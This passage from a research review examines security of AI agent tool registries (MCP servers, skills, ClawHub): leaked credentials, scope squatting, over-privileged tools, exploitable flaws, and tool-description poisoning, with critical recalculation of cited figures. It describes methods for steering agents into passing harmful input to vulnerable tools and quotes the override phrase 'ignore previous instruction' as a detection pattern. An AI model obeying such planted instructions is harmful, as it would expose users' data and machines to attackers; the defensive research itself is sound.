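Li and Gao scanned 5,659 of these configurations and found nine GitHub tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. Such a token can let an attacker change the developer's public repositories, including the server's tool descriptions. Li and Gao told mcp.so about the leaks and received no reply, but when they repeated the crawl they found only one token, which had expired. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working credentials in their much larger collection of skills. Most were for AI services,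 where a thief could run up the owner's bill but couldn't alter the skill.

### Names that are easy to confuse

Lookalike names can mislead users even when the original project is active and secure. To measure the potential for affix-squatting, Li and Gao grouped MCP packages on npm whose names differed only in affixes such as "-mcp", "-mcp-server" and "mcp-". For example, the real package `firecrawl-mcp` and a hypothetical `mcp-firecrawl` would belong to the same group. Li and Gao found 408 groups, and in 80.6% of them the packages had different maintainers.

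It isn't clear what total the 80.6% is based on. Li and Gao write that they excluded groups in which one developer maintained every package, but if they had done so before counting, the share would be 100%. The 408 groups are probably the total before this exclusion, which would leave about 329 with different maintainers.

These groups of similarly named packages could confuse users, but they aren't evidence of attacks, because the method doesn't examine why the names are similar. Firecrawl is a web-scraping tool, and two developers who independently write MCP servers for it are both likely to put "firecrawl" and "mcp" in the name. Evidence of squatting would have to include some sign of deception, such as a false claim to be the official package or harmful code published under a borrowed name. The grouping also doesn't give an upper limit on deceptive names, because it leaves out misspellings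 and every registry other than npm.

Skills often share a name without any intent to deceive. *Agent Skills* (2026) found that 46.3% of skill listings had the same name as at least one other, ignoring capital letters and special characters. *Packaged, But Not Portable* (2026), a study of agent plugins, found 94,837 distinct skill names, 28% of which appeared in more than one plugin. Skills named `code-reviewer` came from 300 different repository owners, who probably chose the obvious name for a skill that reviews code rather than imitating one another.

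Name collisions can cause errors even when no one intends them. The plugin standard that *Packaged, But Not Portable* examined doesn't specify which skill should run if two installed plugins use the same name, so the result depends on the host. Li and Gao found a more serious problem in Cursor when two connected servers each had a tool called `send_email`. Cursor always ran the tool from whichever server came first in its configuration file, even when the model had called the other one. An attacker's tool could therefore receive an email meant for a trusted tool. Cursor acknowledged the behavior and classified it as a functional issue.

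Spira, Cohen and colleagues found in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) that agents can also resolve a request to the wrong repository or to an unregistered name, which an attacker could then claim. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found the same for skills.

### Borrowed scopes on ClawHub

One defense against lookalikes is to include the publisher's name in the tool's name. On npm, only authorized members of the organization `example` can publish a package under the scope `@example`, such as `@example/tool`. ClawHub, the registry for the agent OpenClaw, has a similar rule for plugins. According to OpenClaw's documentation, only the account `@openclaw` can publish a plugin whose name begins with `@openclaw/`.

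ClawHub didn't enforce the rule on scopes consistently. Underhill's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (2026) reports that in June 2026, Manifold Security found 23 plugins under the scopes `@openclaw` and `@clawhub` that belonged to unrelated accounts. They made up about 4% of the 557 scoped plugins in ClawHub's catalog, which contained 1,508 plugins in total. One was named `@openclaw/security-gate`, which a user could easily mistake for an official safety feature. All 23 could execute code, and HEAL Security reports that several had powerful functions such as making payments or exporting an agent's configuration.

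Manifold reviewed all 23 plugins by hand and found no malicious code. Their scopes are still stronger evidence of a problem than a pair of similar npm names, because a scope identifies the publisher and these identified the wrong one. They don't prove that the publishers meant to deceive anyone. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* attributes the gap to ClawHub, which hadn't reserved the official scopes for every package already published.

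Manifold reported the plugins on June 17, and by June 19 ClawHub had unlisted all of them and added a formal dispute process. OpenClaw asks people who claim a scope to provide public evidence, such as a project's release history or control of the same scope on npm.

### Are abandoned tools still in use?

An abandoned tool can harm someone only if people still install or run it and it has either an unfixed flaw or an address that a stranger can claim. Guo and colleagues warn that inactive servers may contain flaws that nobody will ever fix. *Beyond Maliciousness* left the least popular skills out of its sample because "a skill nobody installs exposes nobody".

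The best evidence on how much people use abandoned tools comes from the hijackable skills that Holzbauer and colleagues found on Skills.sh. The median skill had 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032. These figures partly reflect how the skills were selected. GitHub retires the names of repositories with many downloads, so the most popular abandoned projects were already safe from this attack, and the researchers didn't test projects with fewer than five stars. Download counts can also be faked. Anyone could inflate them on ClawHub until a fix reported in March 2026, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts*.

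Past downloads are also a poor guide to how many people a hijacking would affect, because installed skills are local copies. Users who already had the most popular skill would be affected only if they updated or reinstalled it.

An abandoned remote server puts its existing users at risk. If a stranger buys the server's expired domain, agents that still use it will send their requests to the new owner. The six expired domains in the OX study could therefore matter more than hundreds of reclaimable GitHub accounts, but that depends on how many agents still call them, which a list of hostnames can't show.

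The risk from a local MCP server depends on how the user starts it. Li and Gao point out that `npx`, a common command for launching servers, downloads the newest version from npm at each launch if the user has asked for the latest. An attacker who gained control of the npm package could reach all those users the next time they started the server. Taking over the project's GitHub address wouldn't be enough, because npm stores its own copy of the package.

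There is little evidence that suspicious code is concentrated in neglected projects. Holzbauer and colleagues compared repositories that contained scanner-flagged skills with 1,500 randomly chosen ones and found no distinctive difference in age, activity or popularity. Nearly half of the repositories with flagged skills had changed within the past week. However, most of those flags were probably false alarms, so the comparison is better evidence of where scanners raise alerts than of where dangerous skills are found.

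Servers with sensitive functions, such as authentication, also seem to be better maintained. Guo and colleagues report that 58% of them had changed within the past 90 days, compared with 41% of all servers. And a small tool with one simple job may go months without a change because it is finished.

A recently updated tool can still be unsafe. An attacker who claimed an abandoned repository would have to upload new code, which would make the project look recently maintained.

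## Code analysis: permissions beyond what tools need

A registry listing doesn't show what a tool can do to a user's computer or accounts. Android apps have to request access to things like the microphone or the user's location, and the system blocks them from using anything they haven't requested. MCP servers and skills don't have to make such requests, so researchers have to work out from the code and instructions what these tools can reach.

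### Permissions nobody has to declare

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, point out that MCP defines messages and roles but leaves any limits on a server to the host. A skill's developer can list tools, such as the shell or the file reader, under `allowed-tools` at the top of SKILL.md, but the list doesn't restrict which tools the skill can use. According to *Beyond Maliciousness*, at least one major agent runs the listed tools without asking the user to confirm and still lets the skill use all the others.

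Few developers fill in the field. Of the 6,061 listings in that study with a readable header, only 770 declared any tools, and 457 of those (59%) left out something the skill could do. The field also has no way to declare access to passwords or to environment variables, the settings where programs often keep API keys. Some collections use the field more. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library in which 100 of 163 skills declare tools, and 94 of those 100 list a shell, which can run almost any command.

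Studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills found that developers made the opposite error and requested more access than they needed. *Beyond Maliciousness* attributes the difference to enforcement. A phone app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, but an agent skill works just as well if its developer leaves the permissions field blank.

A phone-style permission system would also cover only part of what a skill does. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *SkillGuard* that Android's permissions control calls to protected resources. But a skill's instructions can change what the model decides to do before it makes any call.

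### Counting servers that use privileged calls

Analyzers usually infer what a tool can do by searching the source code for a list of privileged calls, the operations through which a program reaches files, networks or other programs. In Python, for example, `open()` opens a file for reading or writing, and `subprocess.run()` starts another program. More careful analyzers also trace which of these calls each tool can reach. If `get_weather` calls a helper function that contacts a weather service, they count one network call for `get_weather`.

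*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched 2,562 servers from MCP Market for four kinds of calls. Network calls appeared in 1,438 servers (56%) and system calls, such as those that start another program, in 1,237 (48%). File calls appeared in 613 (24%), and calls that handle memory directly in 25 (1%).

They also conclude that less popular servers are riskier, because servers with 0 to 10 GitHub stars account for 1,837 "API calls" and more popular ones for far fewer. But the totals for the star ranges add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers in the study. They therefore appear to count servers rather than calls, and show only that most servers have few stars. Dividing by the number of servers in each range reverses the conclusion for system and file calls:

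| GitHub stars | Servers | Use network calls | Use system calls | Use file calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 68% | 91% | 62% |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Popular servers probably use more kinds of calls because they are larger and do more. *Beyond Maliciousness* found a similar but weaker pattern in skills. On SkillsMP, the share of skills with at least medium exposure or a specific risk finding rose from 35.5% in the least popular group to 42.6% in the most popular.

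The results by category have the same problem. Li and colleagues single out Developer Tools and API Development as the riskiest categories, but these are also the largest, with 626 and 511 servers. System calls appear in 54% of Developer Tools servers and 38% of API Development servers, compared with 81% of the 77 servers for security and testing. These shares are approximate because the category totals add up to slightly more than 2,562.

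Scanning for a fixed list of calls can also miss many capabilities. Bühler and colleagues had a language model read the code and documentation of 296 of the most popular servers and list the capabilities each one needed. It listed network access for 83%, environment variables for 80%, reading files for 74% and writing files for 49%. Popularity explains only part of the gap with the MCP Market study, where 54% of servers with more than 100 stars used network calls and 56% used file calls. The scanner in that study skipped third-party libraries, which many programs use to contact online services.

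Two *AgentBound* researchers listed the capabilities of 48 servers by hand to check the model's output. About 94% of the capabilities the model listed were also on the researchers' lists, and the model found about 96% of the capabilities on those lists.

### Forty privileged calls per server

In *An Empirical Study of Privilege Usage in Large Language Model MCP Servers*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) traced privileged calls from individual tools. They collected 1,609 open-source servers with more than 20 GitHub stars and analyzed a random sample of 200 because part of the work required human checking.

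The researchers first located the function that runs when an agent calls each tool. Python developers usually mark these functions with `@mcp.tool()`, while TypeScript developers register them in several ways. From each function, the researchers built a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and used it to find every call to outside code. They then used a language model to classify whether each call involved a privilege, based on the surrounding code, and reviewed the results.

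The 200 servers had 2,923 tools and 8,148 privileged calls, an average of 40.74 calls per server and 2.79 per tool. A few large servers raise the per-server average. One server from Amazon Web Services (AWS) had more than 400 tools and over 2,000 privileged calls. Without it, the average would be no more than 31 calls per server.

"Privileged" is also a broad label here. Two-fifths of the calls fetched public web content, such as search results or posts on X. Zhang and colleagues include them because an attacker could plant instructions in that content or run up the user's bill for paid searches, but these calls don't expose private data by themselves. Another 24% read private data from remote services. The three types the researchers consider most dangerous made up 29% of calls: running commands or handling files on the user's machine (11%), changing remote data (11%) and managing cloud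 services (7%).

The paper's abstract also reports that 52% of "privilege validations" rely on API tokens and passwords. The 52% is a share of the 200 servers, of which 95 used tokens and 9 used passwords. Another 85 relied only on the user's approval of each call, 6 used OAuth, and 5 used other methods.

A server with a user's password can do anything the account can do. Tokens often have the same problem, because many services issue tokens that work for every function, and users tend to choose the broadest option when they can choose. But some tokens are narrow, and Zhang and colleagues examined the code of the servers, not the tokens users gave the servers. So the 52% is the share of servers that could easily receive too much access, and we don't know how many did.

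### Skills without code

Some programs select which function to call only at runtime, so their calls are hard to trace in advance. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis missed all seven servers written in JavaScript, but running them in a sandbox exposed all seven.

Many skills contain no code to scan, so *Beyond Maliciousness* used a language model to read every file in 6,309 skill listings. Half showed evidence that the skill could run shell commands. About a third could read files, with similar shares for writing files and for using the network, and 13% could reach credentials. Seven in ten had at least one of these capabilities.

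When the researchers ran the skills, they observed shell use in only 518 listings (8%). This is a minimum, because a single session uses only a few of a skill's functions.

Some capabilities are more dangerous in combination. In 628 listings (10%), the skill could access private data, take in content from untrusted sources and send data out. An attacker who planted an instruction in that content might be able to steal the data, although the researchers didn't observe any leaks.

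### When access becomes excessive

None of these counts shows that a tool has more access than it needs. For example, a file manager has to read and write files. Li and colleagues describe a "misinformation risk" in a server that posts to X, because a malicious operator could alter a post before publishing it, but any such server needs the ability to post.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an average of 2.79 privileged calls per tool is a sign of excess, since a tool should ideally have one function and make one such call. But a tool that copies a file to a cloud service needs at least two, one to read the file and one to upload it. The number of calls is also a poor measure of their power, because one call that can run any command is more dangerous than many that look up the weather.

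Measuring excess requires a standard for what a tool needs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, a different team from the one that studied GPT Actions, base theirs on the user's request. They consider an action excessive if it is sensitive and either falls outside the authority the request conveys or is unnecessary to complete the task. For an action *a* and a request *p*, their definition is:

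OverPriv(*a*, *p*) = type(*a*) ∈ *T* and (not Auth(*a*, *p*) or Unnec(*a*, *p*))

*T* is the set of sensitive action types, such as reading private data, sending data elsewhere, running commands and making lasting changes. Auth is true if the request covers the operation, the data it uses, where the data goes and any side effects. Unnec is true if the skill can still carry out the essential steps and achieve the user's goal without the action, even if the output differs.

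An action can meet one condition and fail the other. If a user asks for a translation of a confidential contract, the skill may have to send the contract to an outside translation service to finish the task, but the user may not have agreed to share it. If a user lets an agent read every file in a project, a skill is authorized to open a file of passwords there even when the task doesn't require it.

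### Testing a skill with and without an action

The paper's program, also called SkillScope, applies this definition. It first maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts, including which actions lead to others. A language model then compares each action with the skill's stated purpose and flags those that look excessive or could be excessive under some requests.

For each suspicious action, the program finds the paths through the skill that lead to it. A language model writes a user request for each path that should make the agent follow it, and the program creates any sample files the request needs. The program then runs the skill twice on the same request, once as written and once with the suspicious action removed or disabled. A language model judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the second run still completed the task.

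The paper gives the example of a skill called deep-work, which tracks a user's periods of concentrated work and draws a heatmap of them. Its instructions also tell the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram. Whether that is excessive depends on the request:

| | "Show my deep-work heatmap locally" | "Generate the report and send it to Alex on Telegram" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the request authorize sending? | No | Yes |
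| Can the skill complete the task without sending? | Yes | No |
| Result | Excessive | Justified |

A static scan would find the same instruction to send data in both cases. The skill also told the agent to collect and send network settings and traces of the user's command history, which neither request would justify.

Deleting an excessive action is a poor fix because the same action can be legitimate under another request. When Wu and colleagues deleted the excessive actions from their test skills, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks still worked. Adding conditions instead, such as an instruction to send the report only if the user asks, kept all 249 tasks working and reduced the number of cases in which an excessive action ran from 472 to 54.

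### How many skills exceed the request

Wu and colleagues tested the program on 200 hand-labeled skills, half of them over-privileged. It found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the others. When a language model judged whether permissions were necessary without the results of the two runs, the program found only 82 and wrongly flagged 25.

They then applied it to 68,312 distinct skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP. The first stage found suspicious actions in 8,328 skills, and the paired runs confirmed excessive actions in 6,590, or 9.6% of the total. In 77% of those 6,590, the excess came only from the written instructions, so a scan of the code alone would have missed it.

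The accuracy of the 9.6% figure depends on how often the program wrongly flags ordinary skills. At the rate measured in the 200-skill test, it would produce about 3,700 false alarms in the larger collection, more than half of the 6,590 skills it flagged. But a manual check of 300 flagged skills suggests that 94% of the flags were correct, which would mean about 6,200 correctly flagged skills, or 9.1% of the collection.

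The manual check is more relevant because it used skills from the large collection. The harmless skills in the 200-skill test may have been unusually difficult, since the researchers chose skills to cover a range of sensitive operations. However, the reviewers in the manual check saw the program's explanation for each flag, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They also didn't look for over-privileged skills that the program had missed.

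Of the 16,743 requests the program generated, 7,033 (42%) triggered excessive actions. The program wrote these requests specifically to reach suspicious actions, so 42% is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary requests. The study doesn't show that the developers meant harm, since an honest developer can write an instruction that is too broad, such as telling the agent to gather "sufficient context" before starting.

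### Capable of harm, or holding excess access

The best available estimates are that about 70% of skills can perform at least one sensitive action and just under 10% take actions that go beyond some plausible request. The two figures come from different samples, and the first sample excludes the most and least popular skills. About half of the MCP servers from MCP Market could start other programs or use similar system functions, but none of these studies tested servers against individual requests the way *SkillScope* tests skills.

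The share of tools with excess access is much higher if we count access they never use. About half of the popular servers that Bühler and colleagues examined did not need to write files, and a quarter did not need to read them. Without a sandbox, those servers could still do both, and nearly every other local server or skill has similar unused access. Neither figure covers cases where a model picks a more powerful tool than the task requires, which *FORTIS* (2026) tests.

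Hosts could remove much of this unused access with little slowdown. Bühler and colleagues ran servers in containers that allowed only approved capabilities, which added less than half a second to startup and under a millisecond to a typical operation. A server they built to steal a private login key could no longer read the key. But the container couldn't stop attacks that used only permitted access, such as one that redirected a cryptocurrency payment to a different address.

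## Code analysis and vulnerability records: exploitable flaws in honest tools

A tool with more access than it needs does little harm as long as it does only what its developer intended, but a coding mistake can let an outsider use that access. Estimates of the share of MCP servers with such mistakes range from under 0.3% to 86%, largely because some researchers counted working exploits and others counted scanner alerts.

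### From a tool's input to a shell command

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a desktop computer. One of its 16 MCP tools, `computer_write_file`, takes a file path and the contents to save there. The tool inserts the path into a shell command and runs that command with administrator rights. If the path contains certain punctuation and a second command, the shell runs the second command too. An attacker could use this to take over the container in which bytebot runs.

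Taint analysis finds flaws of this kind by following untrusted input through a program. The analyzer marks any input that an outsider might influence, here the path, as tainted and follows it from one function to the next. If the value reaches a dangerous operation, such as a shell command, without a check that would make it safe, the analyzer raises an alert. A simpler scanner that only searched for shell commands would also flag a tool that always runs the same harmless command.

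The same method can find path traversal, in which a file path leads outside the folder a tool should stay in, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker chooses an address for the server to contact. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of request forgery in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text. Its tool originally checked only that the address wasn't empty, so an attacker could make it fetch pages from the server's private network.

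### Working exploits in 39,884 repositories

Taint analysis can still raise false alarms, for example if the analyzer doesn't recognize a safety check. Sun and colleagues therefore built a program, also called VIPER-MCP, that tries to exploit each suspected flaw. It first runs taint analysis and identifies which tool leads to the dangerous operation. A language model then writes a request that should make an agent call that tool with harmful input. The program gives the request to an agent connected to the server, tracks how far the input gets, and revises the request if the attack fails. A flaw counts only if the attack has a visible effect, such as displaying a file the agent shouldn't be able to read.

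The researchers ran the program on 39,884 GitHub repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. That is fewer than three per 1,000 repositories, but the true rate is higher because the program looks for only three types of flaw: command injection (the bytebot type), path traversal and request forgery. It doesn't check for faulty logins, and it can't attack a server that won't start without an outside service.

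Sun and colleagues also tested the program's attacks on 130 servers with known flaws, and it succeeded on 120. This overstates how well it finds flaws, because the program itself had discovered the flaws in 67 of those servers. If it succeeded on all 67, it succeeded on 53 of the other 63, or 84%. It raised no false alarms on 130 other servers that two security experts had judged free of such flaws.

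The agents sometimes hindered the attacks. In a server called context-sync, the harmful input needed a quotation mark in an exact position, but the agent kept cleaning up the input before calling the tool. The attack succeeded only on the eighth round, after the program had presented the input as text that the agent must not change. Users can't rely on this resistance. In one comparison of attack-writing models, the program using the best one succeeded against 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, depending on which of five models acted as the agent. However, the program gave its requests to the agent directly. An attacker who had to hide a request in a web page or an email would have a harder task.

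### Alerts that nobody confirmed

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025. They scanned only the 583 with at least ten GitHub stars, using SonarQube, a general-purpose static analyzer. It reported 277 vulnerabilities in 42 servers, or 7.2%. (A separate scan of 73 servers for tool poisoning flagged 5.5%.)

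Half of the 42 servers had exposed credentials, such as an API key left in the code. A leaked key mainly endangers its owner. Many of the other alerts had little to do with MCP. Five repositories had more than five alerts each, and 85% of their alerts were in deployment configuration files. All five were larger applications that had added MCP as one feature among many.

Hasan and colleagues also measured how hard the servers would be to maintain. Two-thirds had at least one serious "code smell", a sign of poor design that makes code harder to understand or change. The most common was overly complicated logic, in 60% of servers. SonarQube reported likely bugs in 14.4%, such as loops that never end or functions called with the wrong inputs. These problems can lead to security flaws later, but an attacker can't necessarily exploit them.

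The 86% figure comes from Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*. They examined 222 Python servers with more than 100 stars and found at least one weakness in 191. Two static analyzers, CodeQL and Joern, scanned the servers, and a scanner from Cisco checked some of them. A language model drafted the 54 Joern searches, which the researchers revised until each one ran without errors. Such a search can still flag harmless code, and the paper doesn't report how many findings, if any, were confirmed.

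The scanners produced 15,962 findings, an average of 84 per affected server. More than half concerned missing or faulty authentication (checks on who is calling) or authorization (checks on what the caller may do). A missing login isn't necessarily a flaw on a local server, however.

Kumar and colleagues then scored each type of weakness using two public catalogs from MITRE, a nonprofit that classifies software flaws and attacks:

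Risk = (*LA* × *LE* × *MI*) × (*TS* × *CC*)

*LA* rates how likely an attack is, *LE* rates how likely it is to succeed, *MI* counts the development stages at which the weakness can arise, *TS* rates its typical severity, and *CC* counts the kinds of damage it can cause. All five values come from the catalogs, so a missing login gets the same score on a weather server as on one that controls a company's database.

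The paper places 66% of the affected servers in its "High" or "Very High" risk bands, but these bands are relative. The researchers took the logarithm of each server's total score and rescaled the results so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 100. If every server's total fell by half, all of them would stay in the same bands.

Li and Gao's program, MCPInspect, produced a much lower rate. It found exploitable vulnerabilities in 833 servers, including the chart-drawing server that ran its input as code. The paper's abstract gives this number alongside the study's total of 67,057 servers, but Li and Gao ran the program only on servers from the four link-only registries. Those registries had 52,539 listings, so the rate is about 1.6% of listings, but the rate among distinct servers may differ.

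Hasan's team and Kumar's both left out unpopular servers, but that doesn't necessarily make their samples safer than average. TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You*, an analysis of 9,695 servers, found that popularity, recent activity and verification badges were not reliable signs of security.

### How 17,558 findings became 93

Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, used language models to search about 19,000 MCP repositories for the security company Trend Micro. They checked the results in stages:

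| Stage | Findings remaining |
|---|---|
| An agent using Google's Gemini searches the code | 17,558 |
| The same model reviews the findings | Just over 15,000 |
| The researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
| An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 reviews the sample | 438 |
| The researchers review what is left by hand | 93 |

When Gemini reviewed its own findings, it removed fewer than 15% of them. The agent using Claude rejected 81% of the sample, but human reviewers then rejected nearly four in five of the findings it kept, 438 in all. More than half of these rejected findings made no sense in context. For example, the agent reported that an attacker could use SQL injection, which inserts commands into a database query, to change a database that the tool already let callers change. Another 17% concerned missing logins, which the researchers had told the agent to ignore.

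A study that stopped at the first stage would have reported almost one vulnerability per repository, but only 4.1% of the sampled findings remained after all the checks. That share is a minimum, because nobody reviewed the 1,849 findings that the agent using Claude rejected. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from October 2025, and stronger models might make fewer mistakes. Sun and colleagues instead filtered out false alarms by requiring a working exploit, a test that doesn't depend on a model's judgment of the code alone.

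Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 of the 19,000 repositories contain an exploitable flaw, with a range of 600 to 1,650. They got 770 by multiplying the number of repositories by 4.1%, but the 4.1% is a share of findings. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 findings gives about 610 flaws. The 93 confirmed flaws came from 68 repositories, so the 610 would be in at most about 450 repositories, or a little over 2% of the total. If the last agent wrongly rejected 40% of the real flaws, which is their pessimistic case, the share of repositories with a flaw could approach 4%.

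The paper also reports that 43% of the repositories with confirmed flaws showed signs of AI-written code, compared with at least 20% of all repositories. The signs include emojis and unusually heavy error handling. The comparison is suggestive at best, because only 68 repositories had confirmed flaws, 29 of which showed these signs, and the 20% is a deliberately low estimate.

Researchers also disagree about which flaws in local servers count. Oliveira and Fiser dismissed some because an attacker who could send commands directly to a local server would already have access to the user's machine. Sun and colleagues assume the attacker can influence what the agent reads, and the agent then passes the harmful input to the server. Under that assumption, some of the dismissed flaws would be exploitable. About 42 of the findings that Oliveira and Fiser classified as irrelevant in context could let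 an attacker run code. They acknowledge that some findings in this group may be exploitable if an attacker controls the model.

| Study | What it counted | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Servers with any scanner alert | 222 popular Python servers | 86% |
| Hasan and colleagues | Servers with a SonarQube alert | 583 servers with ten or more stars | 7.2% |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Repositories with a flaw confirmed by hand, scaled up | About 19,000 repositories | About 2% (recalculated) |
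| Li and Gao | Servers that MCPInspect found vulnerable | 52,539 listings | About 1.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | Flaws with a working exploit | 39,884 repositories | Under 0.3% |

The three lower rates are better estimates of how common exploitable flaws are, though all three are probably undercounts. They suggest that at most a few percent of public MCP servers contain a flaw that current methods can find and confirm.

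### Flaws on the public record

When someone reports a flaw in published software, it may receive a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalog of known vulnerabilities. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the catalog for MCP flaws disclosed from January 2025 to February 2026 and found 119 records. Most were irrelevant, because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip packaging, industrial control and other fields. Removing these, duplicates and incomplete records left 24 vulnerabilities: 11 in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in the software kits that developers use to build both.

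Shi and colleagues ran a similar search in February 2026 and identified 35 flaws in open-source servers alone from the 116 records they found. The difference between 11 and 35 must come mostly from how the two teams filtered nearly the same records. The smaller dataset leaves out the Markdownify flaw and a critical flaw in MCP Inspector, an official testing tool, though He and colleagues mention the Inspector flaw elsewhere in their paper. Sun and colleagues, who also searched GitHub's security advisories, collected 63 servers with publicly known flaws.

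Even a complete list would reflect where researchers had looked. Sun and colleagues' single project had produced 67 new CVE numbers by the time they wrote their paper, more than all the earlier server flaws they could collect. Their search raised the count without the servers becoming any more dangerous. Three of the 11 server flaws in He and colleagues' dataset are in Anthropic's own server for the version-control system Git. That server may have been unusually carelessly written, or it may have attracted more scrutiny because Anthropic published it. An obscure server with the same mistakes might never receive a CVE number.

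Many known flaws never enter the catalog either. Shi and colleagues found 18 more by reading public bug reports for 100 popular servers, bringing their total to 53 flaws in 45 servers. Severe flaws are also more likely to be reported, which may help explain why 21 of the 24 flaws in He and colleagues' dataset are rated "High" or "Critical".

The records are more useful for showing what kinds of mistakes developers make. Of Shi and colleagues' 53 flaws, 43 (81%) were the kind that taint analysis looks for, and 27 of those were command injection. SonarQube found problems with input checking in only about one (0.2%) of the servers Hasan and colleagues scanned. It found nothing in the 61 servers that companies maintained for their own products. Hasan and colleagues think the low numbers more likely reflect the limits of current scanners than unusually secure code.

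### How developers respond

Developers fixed 41 of the 53 flaws that Shi and colleagues studied, in an average of 37 days. The other 12 had been public for an average of 92 days when the study ended. Developers had replied to reports of nine of these but hadn't fixed the flaws, and hadn't replied about the other three.

On average, developers changed 204 lines of code across three files to fix a flaw, more than the bytebot example might suggest. In 19 cases they rewrote the code to use a safer method, such as starting a program without going through the shell. In 17 they added input checks, and in the rest they removed the feature or isolated it.

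Four of the 41 fixes didn't work. Input checks are easy to get wrong because the developer has to anticipate every form an attack could take. Markdownify's developer blocked private network addresses, but a user pointed out that attackers could get around the new check using known weaknesses in the software it relied on.

Shi and colleagues propose a way to protect users before a vulnerable tool is fixed. Their program, SpellSmith, adds warnings to a tool's description and has the model reconsider each call before making it. They tested it with 792 malicious prompts and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Without protection, 64% of the prompts succeeded. Asking the model to reconsider reduced this to 3%, and adding warnings specific to each tool left only one successful prompt. The test included no ordinary requests, so it doesn't show how often the model would refuse a legitimate call.

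### Compared with ordinary packages

Hasan and colleagues compare their 7.2% figure for MCP servers with earlier studies of ordinary open-source software, in which 46% of Python packages had at least one security issue and 40% of JavaScript packages on npm depended on code with known vulnerabilities. The comparison doesn't show that MCP servers are safer, because the Python figure comes from a different analysis and the npm figure covers flaws inherited from other packages, which SonarQube's scan of the servers' own code wouldn't detect.

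The median MCP server in the study also had only about 925 lines of code, compared with about 21,000 in a baseline for open-source projects generally, so it had far less code that could contain mistakes. None of these studies ran the same analyzer on MCP servers and on ordinary packages of similar size and age, which a fair comparison would require.

On other measures, the servers looked much like ordinary software. They were updated more often than the open-source baseline and were about as likely to use automated testing and builds. Their code smells and bugs were of kinds already familiar from other projects. He et al. likewise found that none of the six vulnerabilities they examined closely required a new attack technique.

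There is therefore no good evidence that developers of agent tools make more mistakes than other developers, but the same mistake can do more harm in an agent tool. A person who types a harmful command into a program on their own computer gains nothing, since they could already run it, but an agent may take the command from a stranger's email.

Users of agent tools are also less likely to hear about known flaws. Ordinary software usually lists the packages it depends on in a standard file, which scanners can check against vulnerability databases. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 85% of applications that use MCP servers keep their server list in a configuration file, but the file has no standard name. The study also reports that MCP servers have no vulnerability database of their own, so application developers may have to follow each server's project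 directly to learn of flaws.

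## Tool descriptions: poisoning, mismatches and hidden advertising

A tool with sound code can still mislead an agent, because the model chooses tools by their descriptions and doesn't see the code. The best-known danger is tool poisoning, in which a description contains instructions that work against the user. *MCPTox* (2025), a laboratory benchmark built on 45 real MCP servers, reports a success rate of more than 72% against the most vulnerable agent. Estimates of how common poisoning is among public servers range from zero to 5.5%, and the 5.5% comes from just four servers.

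### Where the 5.5% figure comes from

The figure comes from the scan of 73 servers by Hasan and colleagues. They used mcp-scan, an Invariant Labs program that connects to a running server and reads its tool descriptions. Because they had to install each server and supply any passwords and outside services it needed, they drew a random sample of 83 from their 583 servers with at least ten GitHub stars. A fault in mcp-scan limited the first attempt to 60 servers, and a repaired version added 13 more.

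Four alerts among 73 servers give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13%. That range accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the scanner.

Hasan and colleagues call these cases "potential" tool poisoning in the body of the paper, but the abstract omits "potential" and gives the 5.5% shortly after stating that the study evaluated 1,899 servers. Other researchers have repeated the number this way. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) presents it as a finding from 1,899 servers, which would mean about 104 poisoned servers instead of four.

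Possibly none of the four is an attack. Hasan and colleagues compiled their list of servers in March 2025, a month before Invariant Labs publicized tool poisoning. They argue that if an early-stage scanner found this many cases, others probably remain hidden, but that follows only if the alerts were correct.

### Larger searches

Li and Gao searched far more servers with a simpler method. Their program started from the phrase "ignore previous instruction", listed synonyms for each of the three words, and searched the tool descriptions for every combination. It also looked for labels that draw a model's attention, such as `<important>`. It found suspicious descriptions in 18 (0.06%) of the 31,058 servers from which it could extract tools. A server was counted once for each registry that listed it.

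Li and Gao read the 18 descriptions and found that most were demonstrations, including one from damn-vulnerable-MCP-server, a project that teaches people about attacks. Five others contained instructions for the model to call other tools, apparently without bad intent. Li and Gao don't identify any of the 18 as a real attack.

At their rate, a sample of 73 servers would contain an average of 0.04 suspicious ones, so chance is unlikely to explain the four that mcp-scan flagged. The two programs were probably flagging different kinds of text.

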